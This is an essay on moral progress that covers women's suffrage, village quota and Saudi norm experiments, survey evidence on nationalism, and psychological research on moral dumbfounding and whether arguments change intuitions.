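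Across 32 countries, the leaders in office when women won the vote came almost evenly from the left, centre and right. Conservatives in Chile expected Catholic women to vote for them. The restrictions on which women could vote in Norway and Britain also look like bargains, since conservative parties preferred to admit only the women most likely to support them. Democratic Audit's *Militancy shines on the big screen but democratic tactics actually won British women the vote* traces the British law of 1918 to an alliance between the young Labour Party and the Liberal wing of the suffrage movement.

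According to the publisher's description of Teele's *Forging the Franchise* (2018), neither progressive ideas about women nor the pluck of suffragists explains the change. But Teele's essay treats activism as necessary, along with electoral incentives. The campaigns' contribution is hard to measure because nobody has good figures on the size of suffrage movements across countries. Turkey enfranchised women without a mass movement. But where parties did compete for the support of organised women, those women must already have rejected the idea that politics was for men. Party competition, like honour or reputation in accounts of abolition, explains when the law changed better than where the demand came from.

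### Fathers, wages and working mothers

Changes in family life may have affected attitudes more directly. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia's *The Woman Suffrage Movement in the United States* describes coverture, the legal principle that absorbed a wife's political and economic identity into her husband's. Coverture gave a man power over his wife but put his married daughter under another man's power. The economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt explain women's legal gains partly by fathers' concern for their daughters. This explanation fits laws on property and earnings better than the vote, which did less for a daughter's security. A father's self-interest is also hard to separate from moral reasoning. If he wants rights for his daughter but denies them to his wife, he is inconsistent, much like the slaveholder in Lincoln's notes, so self-interest and consistency would both lead him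 to support reform.

Another economist, Claudia Goldin, emphasises paid work, education and contraception. Schooling qualified women for better jobs, and reliable contraception allowed them to finish their training before they had children. This matters more for a career than for occasional work because, as *A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) notes, citing Goldin, a career often requires a woman to delay having children and spend less time on housework. These changes probably made old views of women harder to sustain, but they cannot explain the whole shift. By 1955, five years before the contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States, just over half of Americans told Gallup that they would vote for a woman as president. Attitudes also affect women's education and work, because a young woman is more likely to train as a lawyer if she expects clients and a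 future husband to accept it.

The economists Alessandra Fogli and Laura Veldkamp add an explanation based on learning, and Raquel Fernández has developed a related one. Suppose people fear that a mother's job will harm her children, but few of them know a mother who works. They have little evidence either way, so few mothers take jobs and the evidence stays scarce. Once more mothers work, their neighbours can see how the children turn out, and opinion may change faster. Each working mother adds a little to the trial that Mill said nobody had made. But this explanation is hard to test against history, because women are more likely to take jobs where people already approve.

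### Women leaders in Indian villages

An Indian law avoided that problem by exposing some villages to women leaders more or less at random. At each election since 1998, West Bengal has reserved the top post in a third of its village councils for women, using a lottery-like rule to pick the councils. *Powerful Women* (Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2009) surveyed more than 13,000 people in 495 villages, some of which had been required to have a woman as chief councillor once, some twice and some never.

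Villagers listened to a recorded speech in which a leader answers a complaint about a broken well by asking everyone to contribute money and effort. Half heard a man read it and half heard a woman. They also judged a short description of a leader's decision, in which only the leader's sex varied. In villages that had never had a leadership post reserved for a woman, men rated female leaders as slightly less effective, by about 0.05 standard deviations. In villages that had had one, the gap disappeared. Men there also associated leadership with men less strongly in an Implicit Association Test, with an average score of about 0.03, compared with 0.11 in the other villages. Women's ratings showed no clear bias to begin with and did not change.

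Men's liking for women leaders did not improve. On a 1-to-10 scale of their feelings, men in villages that had never had a quota for women leaders rated male leaders 1.4 points above female ones. In the other villages the gap was, if anything, about 0.2 points wider. A second association test, which paired male and female politicians with good and bad words, showed no improvement either. Beaman and colleagues suggest that some men resented a quota that forced them to accept a woman.

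Men also gave poor ratings to the first women to hold reserved posts, although these women's councils built or repaired more wells, roads and other public works, of similar quality, and villagers reported paying fewer bribes. Men rated the women in councils reserved for a second time as highly as male chiefs. By 2008, councils that were free to choose after being reserved twice picked a woman as chief 18.5% of the time, compared with 11% for councils that had never been reserved. That difference could be due to chance, but there is firmer evidence that women's share of candidates for open council seats rose, from 4.9% to 8.6%.

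The experiment is good evidence that people can learn from examples the law has forced on them. But the men revised a factual belief about what women can do. They still preferred male leaders after losing a belief that had helped to justify that preference, much as Mill would have predicted. Ten years may be too short for a preference to change. West Bengal also had unusually well-run councils, so the result may not hold everywhere.

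### What Saudi men thought their neighbours believed

In Saudi Arabia, private opinion had moved ahead of behaviour. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about thirty from the same part of the city. The average man knew half the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63% of their group would agree.

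The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man could choose between a five-dollar gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who had seen the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. Among the informed men's wives, 6% had interviewed for a job, compared with 1% of the others, and 9% were employed outside the home, compared with 7%. The difference in employment could be due to chance.

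Few of the men seem to have been saying just what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues also surveyed a national sample of about 1,500 men and gave half of them a list experiment. Support was 82% when they asked directly and 80% with the list.

Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for situations in which most people privately hold a view but believe that most others reject it. Imagine 30 men on a street, 26 of whom would be happy for women to work. Each man sees that almost none of the wives have jobs outside the home, and he hears nobody defend the idea. He concludes that the others would disapprove, so he says nothing and his wife stays at home, which gives the other 29 the same misleading evidence. Private opinion can therefore change in many households while the public norm stays the same. In a survey from 2010 and 2011, 77% of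 Saudi men already supported women's right to work, but years later only a small minority of wives worked outside the home. The Saudi study also cites 1968 research showing that most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white people supported segregation.

Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, surveyed more than 66,000 people in 60 countries. Most men in every country thought that women should be free to work outside the home, but people everywhere underestimated the support for this.

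However, people can agree that women should be "allowed" to work and still hold a traditional view of the family. Alkhuzam and her co-authors surveyed 477 students at a Saudi university, who also underestimated support for women's work. Only 14% of the men and 23% of the women rejected the statement that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job. The students knew that their peers felt this way, so there was no hidden agreement on a less traditional view to reveal. When the researchers corrected the mistake about women's work, the students' views on motherhood stayed the same or became slightly more traditional.

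### What is left for reflection

Most of the men in the Saudi experiment already approved of women working. When they learned what their neighbours thought, they acted on their own view without having to reconsider it. A few may have changed their minds, since Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own views again after correcting their guesses. The experiment does not show why most of the men approved in the first place. Argument could have contributed, as could schooling, television and the example of other countries.

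Reflection has a clearer role at the beginning of the suffrage movement. Parties could compete for women's votes, and fathers could support reforms for their daughters' sake, only after somebody had proposed that the law should treat the sexes equally. Wollstonecraft and the Mills reasoned their way to that proposal when almost every institution assumed the opposite. Reasoning was therefore at least an indirect cause of the change, as it was of abolition. Many thousands of women had petitioned Parliament for the vote by the time John Stuart Mill published *The Subjection of Women*, but the petitions do not show how many of them had been persuaded by argument and how many had always resented their position.

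Experience also leaves some moral questions open. A villager who has seen a woman run the council well may conclude that women can govern, but he must still decide whether ability is what should matter in a leader. If he thinks it is, his preference for male leaders is inconsistent with his own standard, and he has a reason to distrust that preference. The Indian study did not test whether men noticed this inconsistency or cared about it.

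Discussion can also matter without changing anyone's moral views, because people may discover that their friends already agree with them. In another Saudi survey, many men said they rarely talked with male friends and relatives about whether women should be allowed to work. These men misjudged other men's views badly, while those who discussed the subject often were nearly right.

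## Is nationalism a case of the same kind?

People use the word "nationalism" for at least four attitudes. A nationalist may believe that her nation is superior to others. She may be hostile to foreigners. She may think that her government, and perhaps she herself, should help compatriots before helping anyone else. Or she may simply be attached to her country, proud when its athletes win and ashamed when its soldiers commit a crime.

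These attitudes often go together, but they don't have to. A Norwegian can love Norway and want Norwegian taxes to pay for Norwegian pensions, yet think Norway no better than Portugal and get on well with Portuguese neighbours. Political nationalists also differ over how much birthplace matters. Curtice and Scholes (2024), in *British Social Attitudes 41*, report that 78% of people who support Brexit think it important to have been born in Britain to be "truly British", compared with 45% of those who favour membership of the European Union. In Scotland, by contrast, supporters of independence are less likely than opponents to say that being born in Scotland matters for being Scottish (50% compared with 59%).

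The belief in national superiority is the part of nationalism most like the old racial ranking. Few philosophers defend that belief or hostility to foreigners, so a decline in either would count as an improvement on most moral views. But it is hard to see who would be better off if the Norwegian stopped caring about Norway, unless her attachment had made her unfair to others. The main dispute is about giving priority to compatriots.

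### Do compatriots come first?

In 1972 Singer argued that if a passer-by ought to ruin his clothes to save a child from drowning in a shallow pond, he also ought to give up money to save a starving child in Bengal. Neither distance nor nationality changes what the child stands to lose. Singer was using consistency reasoning, and he treated nationality much as Lincoln treated skin colour. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued similarly, in a 1994 essay on patriotism and cosmopolitanism, that where someone is born is an accident and should not become a barrier between human beings.

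Both leave room for some priority in practice. A Canadian official knows more about Canada than about Chad, and children do better if particular adults are responsible for them. But on this view the priority is justified only as a division of labour that benefits everyone, and it lapses when a little money would do far more good abroad. Nussbaum has since defended a form of patriotism, partly because love of country can move people to make sacrifices for strangers.

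The British political theorist David Miller replied in *On Nationality* (1995) that nations are communities whose members owe each other more than they owe humanity in general. Friends and colleagues have duties to each other that an impartial observer would not assign them, and Miller thinks compatriots do too. He adds that people accept high taxes and lost elections more readily when they trust those who benefit. But he holds that everyone has basic rights that outsiders must respect and sometimes help to protect.

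The Israeli philosopher Yael Tamir argued in *Liberal Nationalism* (1993) that liberals already rely on national membership without admitting it. They take for granted that citizenship passes mostly by birth and that a welfare state looks after its own members. Tamir also thinks that national membership is part of people's identity and that every nation has an equal claim to self-determination.

That last point answers one of Lincoln's objections, because Tamir accepts that Danes may favour Danes and Kenyans may favour Kenyans. But a racist could also say that every race should favour its own. Miller and Tamir therefore need something that compatriots share and members of a race do not. The obvious candidate is a common life under the same laws, schools and taxes. This difference is relevant, but it supports priority for people who take part in that common life, including a Turkish citizen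 who has worked in Berlin for thirty years, and gives less support to priority for a German who left Germany as a baby.

However this dispute turns out, people can give priority to some and still believe that everyone has equal worth. A mother who feeds her own son first need not think him worth more than the boy next door. Buchanan and Powell, in *Is Evolved Human Nature an Obstacle to Moral Progress?*, define inclusive moralities as those that reject limits on moral standing based on race, nationality or species. By that definition, Miller's morality is inclusive. They also warn that a more inclusive morality is not always better, since it may neglect special ties.

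We can be about as confident that the decline of racism and sexism was an improvement as we can be of any moral claim. We can be confident of this for nationalism only if the word means believing one's own nation superior or being hostile to others. Careful philosophers still disagree about whether people should give priority to their compatriots, so anyone who uses "nationalism" in that sense and cites it as an intuition people have rightly outgrown is assuming the answer.

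### What surveys show

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a group of research institutes that ask people in many countries the same questions, has run four surveys on national identity, in about 1995, 2003, 2013 and 2023. The international release of the latest survey covers 29 countries but not Britain, where the British Social Attitudes survey included the same questions. The table gives the percentages that Curtice and Scholes report.

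| British respondents who… | 1995 | 2003 | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| would rather be a citizen of Britain than of any other country | 69 | 70 | 62 | 49 |
| think Britain better than most other countries | 52 | 46 | 54 | 42 |
| think people should support their country even if it is in the wrong | 23 | 19 | 19 | 14 |
| think it important to have been born in Britain to be "truly British" | 76 | 70 | 74 | 55 |
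| are proud of Britain's history | 83 | 82 | 86 | 64 |

Most of the decline came after 2013. With samples of 904 people in 2013 and 1,611 in 2023, chance cannot explain falls of more than ten points. The survey moved mainly online between those years, as the GSS did in 2021, which may account for some of the decline. The share who describe themselves as British has hardly changed since 1996, at about two thirds, so people seem to have stayed attached to being British while boasting about the country much less.

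Curtice and Scholes find that much of the fall in the importance of birthplace happened within generations, so adults did change their answers, unlike on gender roles. But those answers have moved in both directions. Among people born in the 1940s, the share who thought birthplace important fell from 83% in 1995 to 73% in 2003, rose to 86% in 2013 and fell again to 73% in 2023. Some of that movement must be noise, since each survey included few people born in any one decade, but it looks more like opinion reacting to events than an intuition gradually weakening.

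The figures on pride show some sign of reflection. Pride in Britain's history fell by 22 points in ten years, while pride in its arts and literature fell by one. Curtice and Scholes connect the difference with public arguments about empire and slavery. Yet pride in British democracy also fell by 16 points and pride in the economy by 13, after years of political turmoil and poor growth. Whether Britain is better than most countries depends partly on wages, hospitals and elections, so people can change their answer because the hospitals have got worse, without revising any view about what British people are worth. The decline of racial ranking among white Americans was different, because it was not a response to white people doing worse.

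Nationalism shows no general decline in the rest of Europe, at least up to 2013. Coenders, Lubbers and Scheepers (2020), in *Nationalism in Europe*, combined three of the ISSP questions into a scale from 1 to 5 and compared 20 countries. The questions were whether people would rather be citizens of their own country than of any other, whether the world would be better if foreigners were more like them, and whether people should support their country even when it is wrong. The average was 3.23, slightly more nationalist than neutral, and it barely changed over 18 years. The Dutch had the lowest score, 2.78. Scores tended to fall in countries where they began high and rise where they began low.

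The three answers are not strongly correlated, and the first may measure attachment as much as superiority, so the scale could miss a modest trend. But older people were more nationalistic than younger ones. If that were because of when they grew up, generational replacement should have lowered the average, as it did on race. Either people become more nationalistic as they age, or something else offset the effect of generational replacement.

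Attitudes to immigration swing much more widely than attitudes to interracial marriage or women presidents. Gallup found that 65% of Americans wanted less immigration in the mid-1990s, 28% in 2020, 55% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. This is at best a rough measure of hostility, since someone worried about housing costs can want less immigration without disliking immigrants. Still, nothing in the American record on the other two questions resembles the rise and fall since 2020.

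### Empires, aid and elections

The clearest change is the end of formal empires. In 1945 about 750 million people, nearly a third of the world's population, lived under colonial rule. By the United Nations' count, fewer than two million do now. European governments once openly defended ruling other peoples on the ground that their own nations were superior, which hardly any government would do today.

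But nationalists did much to end empires. Indians, Algerians and Ghanaians demanded independence as nations, and attachment to those nations united their movements. The nationalism that supported empire declined because anticolonial nationalism succeeded. As with slavery, it is hard to separate the effect of moral argument from other causes. France left Algeria after nearly eight years of war, and Britain could no longer afford much of its empire after 1945.

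Foreign aid is a rough measure of how much rich countries prioritize their own citizens. According to the OECD, official aid from its main donor countries was about 0.5% of their national income in the early 1960s. It had fallen to 0.22% by around 2000, then rose to 0.37% in 2023 and fell to 0.33% in 2024. These figures overstate generosity to foreigners, because governments also give aid to win allies and count some of the cost of housing refugees at home as aid. The figures show no sign that rich countries prioritize their own citizens less than they did sixty years ago.

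Nationalist parties have grown. In 2024 the Freedom Party came first in Austria with 29% of the vote, and the National Rally and its allies won 33% in the first round of the French parliamentary election. The Alternative for Germany doubled its share to 21% in 2025. These results do not prove that voters became more nationalistic. Coenders and colleagues found more nationalism in countries where the radical right was strong, but no tendency for nationalism to rise within a country as the radical right's vote grew. Many of these voters may have held the same views for years before a party campaigned on them. If so, the earlier weakness of such parties was poor evidence that the views had disappeared.

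### An experiment in 42 nations

Survey respondents can claim to care about foreigners as much as compatriots without giving anything up. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 18,411 people made choices about money instead. They played a prisoner's dilemma. Each player had ten units, every one worth two and a half minutes' pay at the average wage in their country, and decided how many to give to a partner. The experimenters doubled whatever a player gave. If both gave everything, each ended up with twenty units, and if both kept everything, each had ten. But whatever the partner did, a player ended up with more by giving nothing.

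Everyone played twelve times, each time with a new partner, and never learned what the partner had done. The partner was a compatriot, a person from one of 16 other nations or someone of unstated nationality. On average people gave away about 41% of their units. They gave more to compatriots than to the other partners, by 0.22 standard deviations, which is a small effect by the usual conventions. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations and in the same direction in the other three. It ranged from 0.05 standard deviations in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela.

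In most countries the money was imaginary. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers paid real money to some randomly chosen players, and the preference for compatriots was no different. The preference was also about as strong when choices stayed private as when players expected them to appear online under a pseudonym, so people were not merely protecting their reputations.

Romano and colleagues conclude that the players wanted to favour compatriots more than to harm foreigners, which fits priority better than hostility. But players also expected compatriots to give more, and those who expected this tended to favour them more. A Greek who gives more to another Greek because she expects more in return is acting on a prediction about behaviour, which may be wrong, rather than a view about whose interests matter. The experiment was run only once, in December 2018, so it cannot show whether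 the preference used to be larger. It shows that national partiality was still nearly universal at a time when, in many of these countries, few people would have defended racial partiality to an interviewer.

### Does security widen the circle?

Some writers think such preferences persist because of a limit in human nature. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, calls them evolutionary conservatives and names the psychologist Jonathan Haidt as an example. In Sauer's summary, they argue that concern for others evolved because it helped people's relatives and the partners who returned their favours. Groups whose members cooperated also did better in competition with other groups. An individual who was equally generous to everyone would have borne the burdens of helping without the benefits, so natural selection favoured people who divide the world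 into "us" and "them". On this view, a policy such as open borders will collapse if it needs citizens to care about all of humanity. Conservatives can also point to experiments in which people feel strong concern for one identifiable victim and much less for each of several.

Nations are a problem for this argument because, as Buchanan and Powell note, a nation joins millions of people who will never meet. A soldier who dies for strangers in another province shows concern that already extends far beyond kin and neighbours. If evolution allows that, it is not obvious why such concern should stop at the border.

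Buchanan and Powell base their own theory on an analogy with the water flea. Some species grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect the chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. This armour helps against predators, but it slows the flea down and uses energy, so it is a burden when there are none. Buchanan and Powell propose that people similarly develop an exclusive morality in response to signs that other groups bring violence, disease or competition for scarce food. Where such signs are absent, a more inclusive morality, which they call a "luxury good", can develop, though nothing guarantees that it will. They describe the mechanism as more like a dial than a switch.

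People respond to perceived danger, whether or not it is real. For early humans, trusting a murderous stranger was a much worse mistake than avoiding a harmless one, so Buchanan and Powell expect evolution to have made people quick to see threats. Politicians can exploit this tendency. Nazi propaganda described Jews as a bacillus and as rats, which suggested infection and made them seem less than human.

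Buchanan and Powell support the theory with research linking recessions to racism and epidemics to harsh treatment of immigrants. They also cite experiments in which one player offers a stranger a share of some money, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets made fairer offers. Their historical evidence is looser. They note that abolition and concern for animals spread roughly when productivity began to rise in Britain and western Europe. But Britain was already one of the world's richest countries when its ships carried more captives across the Atlantic than any other nation's, so prosperity at home did not make the enslaved people's interests count.

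### Testing the theory against history

Buchanan and Powell's main national example is the lead-up to the Second World War. Leaders in Germany, Italy and Japan came to believe that nations were in a struggle that the losers would not survive, and that a country must control all the raw materials it needed. Given those beliefs, it made sense to attack before rivals grew stronger. Their attacks made the world as dangerous as they had imagined, and the democracies responded with their own dehumanising propaganda and by bombing civilians.

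The sequence fits the theory well, but the Depression also impoverished the United States and Sweden, and neither turned to fascism. In 1914 Europeans were richer and healthier than their grandparents had been, yet crowds in several capitals cheered the outbreak of war. Buchanan and Powell can correctly answer that many people in 1914 felt threatened. But hostile people nearly always say they feel threatened, so a researcher testing the theory would have to measure the sense of threat before the hostility appeared. Buchanan and Powell accept that perhaps no single observation could refute their theory, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains.

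After Pearl Harbor, the same threat made Americans crueller to one Asian minority and somewhat fairer to another, which suggests that danger does not simply increase exclusion. In 1942 the government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. The next year Congress repealed the law that had barred Chinese immigrants for six decades, because China was now an ally.

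The surveys also count against the simplest version of the theory. Coenders and colleagues found no link between changes in a country's nationalism and changes in its unemployment or its share of migrants, although their period included the financial crisis of 2008. Countries with more migrants were less nationalistic. Individuals who felt threatened by immigrants were more nationalistic, and this feeling was the strongest predictor of nationalism, but nationalism may just as easily cause the feeling. Britain went through a pandemic, falling real wages and high immigration between 2013 and 2023, yet Britons became less exclusive about who belonged. The rise in American group bias after 2020, which also began during the pandemic, fits the theory better.

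Romano and colleagues tested some of the same ideas directly and found that the preference for compatriots was no weaker in countries with a strong rule of law and no stronger in those with more infectious disease. That counts against any theory on which security makes people less partial. It is compatible with Buchanan and Powell's theory, because they expect favouritism towards insiders to vary less than hostility to outsiders. But if security mainly reduces hostility, their theory gives no reason to expect the priority of compatriots to weaken as the world grows richer.

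The timing of these changes is also puzzling. The flea grows its armour while it develops, and Buchanan and Powell mostly describe threats that people meet while their morality is forming. But the British adults who changed their answers between 2013 and 2023, and the Americans who changed theirs about immigration within a year, had grown up long before. Either these answers do not measure the morality that the theory is about, or that morality keeps adjusting in adulthood.

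### Working around the limits

Sauer thinks Buchanan and Powell concede too much. If inclusive attitudes depend on peace and prosperity, they will be missing from poor countries at war, where people need them most. The conservatives would then be right in the cases that matter.

Sauer's main solution is to stop relying on attitudes. Human brains did not evolve to understand prime numbers or the speed of light, but people learned about both by dividing up the work and writing down the results. He thinks institutions can extend cooperation in the same way. Millions of people in many countries help to make a pen, and hardly any of them care about the person who will write with it, but prices give them a reason to cooperate. Democracy similarly gives an ambitious politician a selfish reason to please the majority.

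He also suggests redirecting disgust, which is easier than enlarging sympathy. People can stop being disgusted by an interracial couple and can learn to be disgusted by cruelty. This proposal is riskier, because opponents of reform can redirect disgust just as easily. The Nazi comparison of Jews to vermin also worked through disgust.

The argument from institutions is stronger, but markets alone are not enough to support Sauer's case. The Atlantic slave trade was a market that linked strangers on three continents, but it benefited the sellers and treated the enslaved as goods. A market reliably benefits outsiders only if the law already recognises them as people with rights, and people have to want that law. Voters can also dismantle institutions. The European Union let Britons and Poles cooperate without feeling much for each other, until a majority of British voters chose to leave it.

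Sauer's proposal also changes what we can conclude from international cooperation. If two nations stop fighting because trade has made war too expensive, that is welcome, like the fall in European homicide, but it can happen without any change in intuitions. Reflection enters earlier, among the people who design the institutions. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, did not wait for the French to stop resenting the Germans before proposing to put French and German coal and steel under a common authority, so that war between them would become materially impossible.

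## Can discussion change moral intuitions in experiments?

Historians cannot tell which Britons turned against slavery because of an argument, but psychologists can test an argument's effect by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing the two halves afterwards. Any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the argument. This doesn't show whether the same argument would work outside the laboratory.

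The most influential theory of moral judgement predicts that such experiments will seldom find much change in people's intuitions. In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that people usually feel at once that an act is right or wrong, and start reasoning only when someone asks them to justify the verdict. They think they are weighing the evidence impartially, but they are reasoning like a lawyer building a case for a client. For example, people who believe that life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion. Haidt points out that they may have adopted the belief because it supports their feeling that abortion is wrong, rather than the belief having led them to oppose it. Similarly, a white Southerner in 1950 might have thought Black children less intelligent only because this justified the segregated schools he already favoured. Refuting the belief would then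 not have changed his mind about segregation.

Haidt also cites a 1979 experiment on students with strong opinions about the death penalty. When they read research on both sides, they accepted the studies that supported their views and criticized the others.

However, Haidt thinks moral views can change. Friends can change someone's intuition merely by judging differently. A speaker's reasons can also change it, if they make the listener see the case differently and feel differently about it. Someone thinking alone can change her own intuition by imagining herself in another person's place. Haidt even accepts that people sometimes overrule an intuition by logic alone, but he expects this to be rare and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak. When it is strong, he thinks the person still feels it while stating the reasoned verdict aloud, like the woman on the Alabama bus.

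Haidt could accept that discussion weakened old prejudices, but he would disagree with Singer about how it did so. On Haidt's account, Lincoln's imaginary slaveholder changes his mind mainly because he pictures himself in chains, rather than because he runs out of differences between himself and his slave. When two people start with strong and opposite intuitions, Haidt expects argument to do little except perhaps push them further apart.

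### People who cannot say why

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from responses to a story about a brother and sister, both college students, who have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, tell nobody, decide not to do it again and feel closer afterwards. Most people say immediately that it was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the pair will suffer emotionally, although in the story neither does. Many end up saying they can't explain it but just know it is wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, which means maintaining a moral judgement without being able to support it.

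For many years the evidence for dumbfounding came from one study of 30 people, which Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy wrote up in 2000 but never published in a journal. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes how they also told the students a story about cannibalism, offered them juice in which a sterilised cockroach had been dipped, and invited them to sign away their souls. An interviewer challenged the students' reasons. The share who said that what the siblings did was acceptable rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end.

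A net 15% of the students who began by condemning the act changed their judgment during a single conversation with the interviewer, even though the act breaks one of the strongest taboos. The study is better known for the 68% who still condemned it. The study was small, so the 15% is only a handful of students, and some of them may simply have tired of arguing.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that such students had reasons all along, because they did not believe the story. Readers interpret fiction using what they know of the world, and most people doubt that siblings could do this without damaging their relationship. In one study, they put students through an interview like Haidt's, and most of those who condemned the act ended up saying they had no reason. Yet all 21 of these students still doubted that the act would be harmless. Most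 of those who could explain why they had dropped their reasons said they had felt pressed to, or had understood the interviewer to mean that they had to assume nobody was hurt.

In a further study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. These students had to believe both that the siblings came to no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen met both conditions, and four of them had condemned the act. The researchers showed these four the conflict in their answers. One withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth stuck to his judgement but could not defend it. Royzman and colleagues therefore estimated that one person in 53, about 2%, was dumbfounded.

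The estimate is low partly because it counts 39 people, out of 53, who could not have qualified as dumbfounded whatever they said in an interview. The stubborn student was one of the four who did qualify for an interview, or 25%, but four people are too few to give a meaningful rate. The two women who changed their answers are more interesting, because each resolved a conflict between a principle and a judgement, as the method of reflective equilibrium recommends.

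The students' doubts about the story also don't show that doubt caused their verdicts. As Royzman and colleagues acknowledge, people who think an act is wrong tend to infer that it must hurt someone. If the students first felt that the act was wrong and then concluded that it would harm the siblings, they could give a reason for their judgement, but Haidt would still be right that the judgement came from intuition.

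Later research suggests that dumbfounding is real but less common than Haidt's figures implied. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) found rates between 16% and 32% in its final study, depending partly on whether it counted answers like "it's just wrong". *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter measure, counting only people who chose the answer that the act was wrong but they could not think of a reason. It found dumbfounding among Chinese students, in an Indian sample and in a mainly Middle Eastern one. It also reports that about half of the people Royzman's criteria exclude should have been counted.

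*Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the effects of mental distraction, with 1,686 participants. Distraction made people less likely to give reasons and more likely to be dumbfounded, but it did not change their judgements. If they had been reasoning their way to those judgements on the spot, one would expect distraction to change some of them. The result fits Haidt's theory, though the judgements could also rest on reasoning that people did years earlier.

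Kumar and May object that someone who cannot state a reason may still have one. Participants may infer unconsciously that incest is risky, and a reckless act can be wrong even if it turns out well. Or they may think that "it was incest" is reason enough, and fall silent only because the interviewer seems to want a justification of the whole rule, which moral philosophers also find hard to provide. These are good replies to the claim that moral judgement involves no reasoning, but they give less support to the argument from past prejudices, which is about deliberate reflection.

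McHugh, Zhang and colleagues think people are dumbfounded about taboos such as incest because they learn them by repetition and rarely hear them discussed. In 2016, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. The old prejudices, by contrast, were openly argued for. Writers defended slavery and segregation in many books, and supporters could usually give reasons for their views, so Haidt's image of moral reasoning as a lawyer defending a client fits them better than dumbfounding does.

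### Disgust and the order of events

If feelings drive moral judgements, changing a person's feelings should change her judgements, even when the feeling has nothing to do with the case. In several experiments that seemed to confirm this, people exposed to a foul smell or given something bitter to drink judged others' conduct more harshly. But Kumar and May report that an analysis of published and unpublished studies found a minuscule effect at best, which may exist only because journals prefer to publish positive results.

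This weakens the claim that any passing disgust, such as disgust at a bad smell, can shape a moral judgement, but not the more plausible claim that disgust at the act itself does so. A segregationist's revulsion at a mixed marriage was disgust of the second kind.

Kumar and May also argue that the reasons people give after making a judgement can still affect later judgements. If a man justifies a promotion to his friends by saying that the best candidate should get the job, they can hold him to that standard next time. Two people who both reason like lawyers may also do better together than alone, because each has a motive to find the flaws in the other's case. Courts rely on the same idea, but they also have a judge to decide between the two sides, which ordinary discussions usually lack.

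### Does a better argument persuade more?

Psychologists can test whether people respond to the quality of reasons by giving some people a good argument and others a bad one. In 2012 Paxton, Ungar and Greene did this with the story of the siblings. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings did nothing wrong. The strong argument was meant to debunk the automatic aversion to incest by explaining its evolutionary origin. It persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had to spend time thinking before they answered. The experiment came close to an ideal test of the argument from past prejudices because it combined a powerful intuition, a debunking argument and a controlled amount of time for reflection.

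The result did not replicate. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiment twice with much larger samples of Czech students, registering their plans in advance. Half of the students had two minutes to reflect and half had none. In the first experiment, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made a difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument was slightly more persuasive than the weak one, but thinking time did not increase its advantage. Herec and colleagues allow that the original effect may exist only in certain groups or settings.

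Paxton and his colleagues also asked people to solve puzzles before judging dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In a typical puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Solvers have to resist the intuitive answer that the ball costs ten cents to see that it costs five. People who solved such puzzles first were more willing to sacrifice one person for the many. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the 2012 findings, at least one of which concerned the puzzles.

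Arguments have had more success against abstract principles. Kumar and May describe a 2015 experiment in which most participants strongly agreed that one should take whatever means necessary to save the most lives. They became less confident after reading about a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five others. This is also reflection, but the participants revised a principle in response to an intuition. If the usual story about racism is right, people there did the reverse and revised their intuitions in response to principles.

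### Meals and donations

Rating a story about imaginary siblings has no consequences for the participant, so some researchers have looked at what people do with food and money. Kumar and May summarise an experiment that Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran in a university ethics class. Some students, chosen at random, studied an article against eating meat from factory farms, which relied on the principle that causing pain is wrong unless there is a good enough reason. The other students studied an argument for giving to charity. All received vouchers for the campus dining hall, which let the researchers see what they bought. In the following weeks, those who had studied the meat argument bought slightly more meatless meals than the others. The researchers published a replication in 2023.

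This is some of the best evidence that a moral argument can change behavior, because the comparison group also studied ethics and the effect outlasted the lesson. But the effect was small, and we can't tell from the purchases what changed in the students' minds. Most of them presumably already agreed that needless pain is wrong. They may have learned something about factory farms from the article, or noticed that their lunch conflicted with a principle they held. Either way, they applied an old intuition to a new case, like the Britons who gave up West Indian sugar.

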